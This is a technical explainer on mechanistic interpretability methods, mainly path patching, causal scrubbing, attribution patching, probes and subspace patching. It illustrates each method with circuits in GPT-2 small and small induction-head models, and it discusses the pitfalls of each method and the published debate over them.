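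Besides performing induction, head 1.5 attends to words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. This behavior accounted for much of the remainder, and adding the paths it needs raised the total to 73.5%. The claim that head 0.0 informs head 1.5 therefore describes only one of head 1.5's functions.

Causal scrubbing is a more general version of this test. It replaces each internal value with one from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Researchers applied it to induction heads in what appears to be the same two-layer model. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and scrubbing under the simple account recovered 35% of that increase. A refined version lets the keys and queries draw on the last three tokens, and it treats three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token. This version recovered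 86%. Adding rules for how the previous-token head behaves around quotation marks and a few common words raised the figure to 89%.

These figures look better than those from path patching partly because causal scrubbing covered only predictions after tokens for which induction tends to help, and because it compared average losses, so improvements on some tokens could offset damage on others. The keys alone scored 79% under causal scrubbing but 53% under path patching, even though the scrubbed version put tighter limits on what the previous-token head could read.

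These tests show whether a set of paths is sufficient, but not whether it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority passes the test perfectly, even though the omitted components also contribute to the vote. A link may therefore transmit information even when a hypothesis that omits it passes.

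### Choosing the contrasting prompt

A path patch detects only information that differs between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues showed how much the choice of prompt matters by replacing the whole output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on six kinds of prompt. They used activation patching, but path patching requires the same choice. The table gives the logit difference for each kind of prompt.

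| Repeated name in the source prompt | First-clause position unchanged | First-clause position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Varying only the names would therefore miss the effect of position, which is the larger part of what these heads contribute.

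A very different contrasting input has the opposite problem of removing many kinds of information at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-" and measured how often it continued with another number, normally 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of head 5.6, this fell to 82.5%. When they instead took the head's input from a prompt with a different number, it was 88.0%. For head 6.1, the figures were 83.9% with noise and 88.3% with a different number. They suggest that both heads help the model recognise that the token is a number, which stays true when one number replaces another.

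Both prompts are valid, but they test different things. The one with noise tests whether the heads contribute to this behaviour at all, and the one with the other number tests whether they convey *which* number it is. A report of a link should therefore name the contrast. An experiment can test the claim that head 8.6 passes head 9.9 the position to avoid, but the claim that head 8.6 passes information to head 9.9 doesn't specify what result would count against it.

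### Replacement values that the model never meets

Kadem and Zheng note that replacing a head's output with its average is less likely to produce unusual activations than replacing it with zero. But the average can also be an output the model never produces. For example, if a sender writes +2 when the first name is the one to avoid and −2 when the second one is, the average is 0, which doesn't occur on any prompt.

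Replacing the sender's output with its average can make two heads appear linked when they are not. Suppose the sender writes either +2 or −2 along a direction that the receiver ignores, and an MLP between them responds only to values between −1 and 1. The MLP stays inactive on real prompts, but the average, which is 0 if both values are equally common, activates it and changes the receiver's query. The experimenter would see an effect and conclude that the sender informs the receiver, although no information passes between them on any real prompt. Replacing +2 with −2, a value taken from another prompt, would correctly have no effect.

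Replacing only one chosen direction in a sender's output can be misleading in a similar way, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows for the IOI task.

Replacing the sender's output with its output on another prompt ensures that the sender can produce the replacement, but the receiver may still get a combination of inputs that never occurs naturally. For example, the output of head 8.6 may mark the first name as the one to avoid while the output of head 7.9 marks the second. The result also depends on which prompt supplied the replacement, so the experimenter has to average over many prompts. A useful check is to repeat the patch with output from a prompt that is worded differently but carries the same information. If the effect is as large as when the information differs, the mismatch between the replacement and the receiver's other inputs is probably the cause.

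*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance for every value that the other components could take when the input varies within a small range. This is stricter than testing one replacement because it rules out a lucky choice of constant, but only within that range.

### Choosing the output measure

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't change when a patch shifts both logits equally. If a patch lowers both by 3, the model may stop predicting a name at all. The probability of "Mary" would fall in that case, but it also depends on heads that only make names in general more likely, which may be irrelevant to how the model chooses between the two.

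Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the patch. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend averaging it over prompts because it can't be negative, so opposite effects can't cancel.

However, *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that KL divergence can't distinguish a link that favours the correct answer from one that works against it, and that searches based on it sometimes leave out components with an important negative effect. In the IOI circuit, these might include heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name. Reporting the signed change in the logit difference alongside the KL divergence avoids much of the problem, and both can be computed from the same run.

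Percentages can also mislead. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on clean prompts and 10.1 when everything comes from the contrasting prompt. A hypothesis that leaves the loss at 1.1 explains 90% of the difference, but the probability of the correct token has fallen from 90% to 33%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about such cases and suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess instead.

### Gradient approximations

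Testing every link with path patching takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Patching* estimates that GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 links, each of which needs at least one run. With 200 pairs of prompts, that would be about two million runs.

Edge attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Syed and colleagues, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For a link from component u to component v, it computes

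score = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ)ᵀ ∂m/∂xᵥ

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean and contrasting prompts, xᵥ is the receiver's input and m is the output measure. The gradient ∂m/∂xᵥ gives the change in m for a tiny change in the receiver's input. The score assumes that the same rate holds for the whole replacement. Each MLP is a separate component here, so a route from a head through an MLP to another head counts as two links, unlike in Wang and colleagues' version of path patching.

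The assumption fails badly when the receiver's softmax is saturated. Suppose a receiver splits its attention between two keys, the first scores 10 points higher than the second, and replacing the sender's output would change this difference to −2. The first key's weight would fall from nearly 1 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at a difference of 10, so the gradient predicts a change of only −0.0005. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the general problem that a near-zero gradient gives a near-zero score no matter how much the component matters.

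The integrated-gradients version, which Hanna and colleagues developed, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs:

score = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ)ᵀ (1/T) Σₜ ∂m/∂xᵥ, evaluated at T points on the path

In the example, four points at leads of 8.5, 5.5, 2.5 and −0.5, the midpoints of four equal steps, give an estimate of −0.93, close to the true value. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because they make the error shrink as 1/T² instead of 1/T without extra computation. The method still needs a new gradient for every point.

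Several recent papers have measured how accurate the simpler approximation is, though mostly for single components rather than for links. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the main source of error is how the rest of the network responds to the replacement, not the nonlinearity in the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature made the estimates worse than no correction.

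One proposed score flags unreliable estimates without an exact patch. The score is the size of the approximation's next term, which accounts for curvature, divided by the size of the estimate. A value well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the softmax example, the score would be about 6, warning the experimenter to distrust the tiny estimate. But adding the curvature term once would change the estimate only to −0.004, so this case would need several smaller steps or an exact patch. In Llama-3.1 8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

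The errors also seem to be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example, and that each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. They could therefore measure the effects exactly on some prompts and use the results to correct the estimates on others. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75–79%. They acknowledge that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from those components works when the experimenter patches many at once.

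The approximation's accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the approximation gave its largest positive estimate for changes to words about direction, but the exact effect of those changes was negative.

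Results for whole circuits are similarly mixed. Edge attribution patching did well on IOI in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. But in early tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models match brackets, the circuits it produced didn't reproduce the model's behaviour reasonably well. The paper went back to exact activation patching and kept all the MLPs in the circuit to limit the computation.

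Even exact effects can vary with the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeats the search on resampled data and measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of links they share divided by the number found in either. If two searches each return 100 links and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. A link that appears in only some of the searches needs an exact test on more prompts before anyone relies on it. The gradient estimates are therefore most useful for choosing which links to patch exactly, and that choice should include a sample of low-scoring links.

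### Self-repair and redundant senders

Path patching can miss a real link because, in step 4, all components after the receiver respond to its altered output and may compensate for it. This is a particular risk in the IOI circuit, where other heads largely compensate for the loss of the three name-mover heads. Patching only the name-mover heads' queries leaves the queries of their backups intact, so the backups can still attend to "Mary".

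*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in this case to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. Without the name-mover heads there is less to suppress, so these two heads lower the score of "Mary" less. This part of the self-repair doesn't require any head to take over the name-mover heads' function.

Self-repair isn't limited to IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of individual heads in Pythia 1B with their output on other text, using a million tokens of the model's training data. It measured

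self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

A head might contribute 2 to a token's logit. If replacing its output removes that contribution but the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and left a small effect. With enough prompts, an experimenter may therefore still detect the link but will underestimate it.

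One remedy is to freeze all the later heads in step 4 too, so that they can't compensate. This takes no additional runs, but it measures what the receiver itself contributes to the answer, not how the intact model would respond, and it misses any effect the receiver has through later heads. Comparing the results with and without this freezing gives an estimate of how much self-repair there is. Measuring the receiver's attention pattern avoids the problem altogether, but doesn't show that the link affects the answer.

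An intervention can also miss a link when several heads send the same information. For example, if the output of one S-inhibition head is replaced, the other three may still provide enough signal to keep 9.9 from attending to the first "John". The ablations of the 30-head community in GPT-2 small suggested the same kind of redundancy.

Experimenters can patch several senders together, as Wang and colleagues did with the S-inhibition heads, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 possible senders in earlier layers, which make 5,778 pairs and 204,156 groups of three. Experimenters therefore have to choose groups using other evidence, such as similar attention patterns or large terms in the decomposition of the receiver's score.

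Testing a circuit on poorly chosen groups of heads can give false confidence in it. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their IOI circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the results should have been similar. They were similar for random groups and for whole types of head. But a search that built groups one head at a time to maximise the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These groups mixed heads of several types, so researchers would be unlikely to choose them by hand.

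Joint patching also doesn't show which senders in the group matter. An experimenter can measure one sender's contribution by patching the others first and then seeing how much patching this one adds. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to justify including each head in their circuit. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first. Removing the head as well then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

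Removing other heads can create the contribution that the experimenter then measures. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads by removing the name-mover heads, and some of the eight had contributed little before the removal. An effect that appears only after other senders are removed shows that a head can supply the information, not that it does so in the intact model. To check whether it does, the experimenter can calculate the sender's term in the receiver's attention score on the unpatched run. If the term already favoured "Mary" over "John", the sender was probably contributing and the other senders were hiding its effect. If the term was near zero and grew only after the others were removed, the sender is a backup.

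## When a change in an intermediate state is valid evidence

Path patching usually measures changes in the model's answer, but self-repair can keep that answer almost unchanged. Measuring an intermediate state instead, such as the receiver's attention scores, can avoid this problem. Researchers use intermediate states in three kinds of experiment, but only one tests whether one head passes information to another. The table shows all three for S-inhibition head 8.6 and name-mover head 9.9.

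| Experiment | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to predict from 9.9's query which name to avoid | The query contains this information |
| Replace the output of 8.6 and record how 9.9's attention scores change | 8.6 passes information to 9.9 (transmission) |
| Replace the query of 9.9 and record how the answer changes | The model uses this query on the task (behavioural use) |

A positive result in one row doesn't imply a positive result in another. Head 9.9's query may contain the position to avoid because head 7.9 supplied it and 8.6 contributed nothing. Replacing the whole query also replaces what other components contributed to it. To show that the model uses the link from 8.6 to 9.9, the experimenter has to insert the query that 9.9 computes when only 8.6 has changed, as path patching does.

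### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Most probes are linear. They compute w·x + b for a recorded vector x, where w and b are learned from labeled examples. If the probe then correctly predicts the labels of new examples, the label is decodable from x.

Being able to decode information from an intermediate state is only weak evidence that one head passes it to another. For example, a previous-token head writes at every position, so a probe could probably identify the previous token anywhere in a text. But the induction head makes almost no use of that information when the text has no repeats.

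*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compares probes with interventions in small models that predict nested brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Depth is the number of open brackets, so after each bracket in "([{}])" it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The models have two layers, 0 and 1, with one head per layer, and got at least 98% of closing brackets right when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

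In one of these models, a probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. A second probe estimated how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.35. Sharma and colleagues then edited the residual stream to remove the directions the probes had found. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in four harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions did not lower it either. Removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the test could have detected a loss.

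Blocking a single attention link had a much larger effect. When the layer-1 head could no longer attend to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant brackets fell by 96.7 points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

These results show that a model can contain decodable information that it doesn't need at that point. The model could still use depth earlier, because the probes read the stream after the last layer, and the researchers apparently removed the directions there too, after the layer-1 head had computed its attention. When they removed the same directions from that head's queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the head probably uses this information, but they report no random control for this test. Removing 8 random directions from the stream had lowered accuracy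 by 48.5 points, so some of the drop in attention may be unrelated to depth or distance.

Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching to find where the model retrieves the bracket type. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original state at the position of the prediction. Restoring it after layer 0 recovered none of the correct answers, but restoring it just after layer 1's attention recovered all of them.

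The full recovery was guaranteed, as noted in the paper, because only an MLP and the output step come after layer 1's attention, and both work on that position alone. The zero recovery is more informative because the layer-0 head could have brought the bracket type to that position earlier, but in this model it had not. In one model trained from a different random start, layer 0 did the retrieval instead.

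None of these experiments tests whether the layer-0 head passes information to the layer-1 head. Blocking attention to the opening bracket removes everything the layer-1 head reads there, including the bracket's own embedding. The layer-0 head attends broadly enough to count brackets, so it may still help the layer-1 head find the right one. An experimenter could test this by replacing the layer-0 head's output only in the layer-1 head's queries or keys and measuring the layer-1 head's attention to the matching bracket.

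### Conditions for a test at the receiver

A change at the receiving head can show that information was passed even if the model's answer stays the same, but this depends on what the experimenter changes and measures. The measured state must lie on the route being tested. In a test of the link from head 8.6 to head 9.9, a change in 9.9's attention scores can count as evidence, but a change in the scores of another layer 9 head can't, however large it is.

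The measurement also has to come after the receiver's own projection. Replacing the output of head 8.6 always changes the stream that head 9.9 reads, because the stream is a sum that includes that output, but only part of the change reaches 9.9's query. The query matrix responds only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and on average that subspace contains a twelfth of a random vector's squared length. The measure is again the difference between attention scores if the link is through queries or keys, and the receiver's output if it is through values.

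As in path patching, the experiment should change only the sender's output, replacing all of it with an output that the sender produces on a real prompt.

Finally, the change needs a scale. Almost every pair of heads in different layers has some channel, so almost every patch changes the receiver's scores a little. The experimenter can compare the change with the natural difference between two kinds of prompt:

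share = change caused by the patch / natural difference

Suppose the first name's lead over the second in head 9.9's scores is 3 when the first name is correct and −3 when the second is. The natural difference between the two kinds of prompt is then 6. If replacing the output of head 8.6 with one from the opposite kind of prompt lowers the lead from 3 to 1.5, the change is 25% of the natural difference. A change of 0.01 would be real but negligible. A lead of −20 would suggest that the patch had pushed head 9.9 into a state it never reaches on real prompts.

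Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, used natural variation in a similar way to check the patched vectors themselves. For three common intervention methods, they found that patched vectors were further from natural vectors than natural vectors were from each other. Results from these methods can still be valid, because the difference may lie in directions that don't affect later components.

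### What the final output can hide

The receiver computes its scores before any later component runs, so later self-repair can't mask a change in them. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give an example of how much you can miss by measuring only the final output. They trained a two-layer model without MLPs on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images and the digits for their labels. The correct answer here is 0.

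All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. But the strongest head alone was enough for 98% accuracy, and several of the others also did well alone. Someone who removed one head at a time and looked only at the model's answers would have dismissed most of these heads.

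The senders overlapped too. Each of the three previous-token heads in the first layer was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. If two senders both help an induction head find the right position, removing one may hardly change the induction head's attention weight on that position, even though its attention score still falls.

However, the receiver's change may not matter to the task. In this model, disrupting the keys of one weak induction head would probably shift its attention but leave accuracy near 100%. That would be good evidence that information was transmitted, but no evidence that the model's behaviour depends on it. To test for that dependence, an experimenter would have to insert the changed attention pattern into an otherwise normal run, perhaps with some of the other induction heads removed.

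Singh and colleagues also fixed intermediate states to separate the first-layer heads' direct effect on the answer from their effect through the second layer. They removed the first-layer heads' outputs but kept the second layer's original attention patterns and values. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads contributed almost entirely through the second layer.

### Fixing internal states during training

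Singh and colleagues also fixed states throughout training, which they call clamping, to explain why induction heads form suddenly. In their model, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly, possibly because several parts have to work together. If the output depends on a product a·b·c and all three numbers start near zero, increasing one of them barely changes the output until the others have grown.

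To separate the parts, they supplied the correct result of some steps from the start and let the model learn the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Flat, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
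| Copying | The first layer and matching | A short flat stretch, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | A smooth decline |

They concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's information about previous tokens, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. When the model had more labels to choose from, it learned copying much more slowly and induction heads formed later, while matching took about as long to learn as before. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

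Clamping gives stronger evidence than a score tracked during normal training. An induction score and the model's accuracy may rise together because both depend on something else, whereas clamping changes one part and shows how the rest then develops. However, the clamp on the first layer made the task easier than normal, because it gave the second layer the previous token and the current token separately. In a normal run, the two are added together in the residual stream.

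Clamping shows which steps delay learning, but it doesn't test whether a particular head in the finished model passes information to another. A preparatory experiment is more relevant to that question. Singh and colleagues froze a first layer from a finished model and trained a new second layer on top of it. The new layer learned much faster when the frozen one came from a run with the same starting weights. First layers from other runs did the same job but probably wrote their results in different directions. So a sender's output can contain the right information in a form that a given receiver can't yet read, which is another reason to measure after the receiver's projection.

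### The subspace patching illusion

The requirement to replace a sender's whole output matters because a patch can create a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a very small network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the number to the output.

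Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the hidden values from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The patch has used the difference in h₁ to set h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never takes on any input. The output nevertheless becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as one would expect if the direction carried the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose replacement produces the expected answer. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name-mover heads, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference disappeared when the replacement came from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. A value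 above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they replaced | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "the next weights" are the query matrices of the name-mover heads. In the bottom row, replacing the MLP's whole hidden vector with a real one from the other prompt made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so this MLP doesn't normally pass on the position that the model should avoid. Replacing only one direction made the MLP appear to pass on that position.

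Measuring the receiver would not have exposed the problem. The patch strongly changed the MLP's output along the direction that shifts the name-mover heads' attention from one name to the other, so the heads' attention scores would have changed. An experimenter could then have concluded that the MLP normally passes information to them.

Measurements at the receiver helped confirm the direction in the stream. Makelov and colleagues calculated which change in the stream would most shift the name-mover heads' attention between the names. This change had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction DAS had found, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS had used only the model's answers, so the agreement is good evidence that the name-mover heads read this direction.

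### The reply and later tests

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's natural activations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine direction may also have an ignored part. If so, losing some of the effect when that part is removed would not show that the direction isn't genuine.

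Their main example is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the small network, which isolates h₃ and should count as genuine. Its component along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this component from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept.

That figure depends on the length of the vector. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this calculation it does the opposite.

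The test fails in this network with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes. Without it, that direction retains 40% of its effect, a larger share than the genuine direction retains. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction between genuine and misleading directions artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. The evidence from GPT-2 small therefore matters more.

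Wu and colleagues object to that evidence too, because the patch inside the MLP changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a null result, and point out that the logit difference can change by a large percentage without changing the answer. But counting changed answers also misses heads that do pass information. In their own experiments, DAS could not change the answer through any single head in layer 8, and changed it less than 20% of the time through heads 8.6 and 8.10 together. Both are S-inhibition heads, which are known to affect the name-mover heads. When several heads share a signal, a gradual measure such as the logit difference is more informative.

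Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test prompts used different names and sentence templates.

The reply doesn't explain the −8%. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because DAS found an even more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. Since DAS can succeed with random weights, its success isn't good evidence of what the model learned.

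Grant and colleagues shifted the focus from the geometry of directions to whether a patch activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the model that is inactive on natural inputs. They did not resolve how to detect one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested detection methods by planting such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which patches had depended on them.

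DAS often found the planted pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on them, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its natural range. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, at most 7% of successes did. An optimised search therefore seems most likely to mislead when the model's own signal is harder to use than an alternative pathway.

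Checking whether the patched vector looked natural didn't help. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were closer to natural vectors than genuine patches were, by two common measures of distance. Liu and Chen got better results by holding later MLP neurons within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.82–1.00 at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. The score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unnatural.

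In the unmodified models, replacing the whole stream vector at one position never produced a success that depended mainly on neurons outside their natural range. For each standard method, including DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did. But when DAS could not use the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen could not confirm that they were false.

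This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the method flagged at most 2.6% of the successes in which every neuron stayed within its range, compared with 80–94% of those that used the more visible planted pathways. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a patch that misleads by changing where a later head attends. An experimenter testing a link between heads therefore has to compare the receiver's queries, keys and scores with their natural values.
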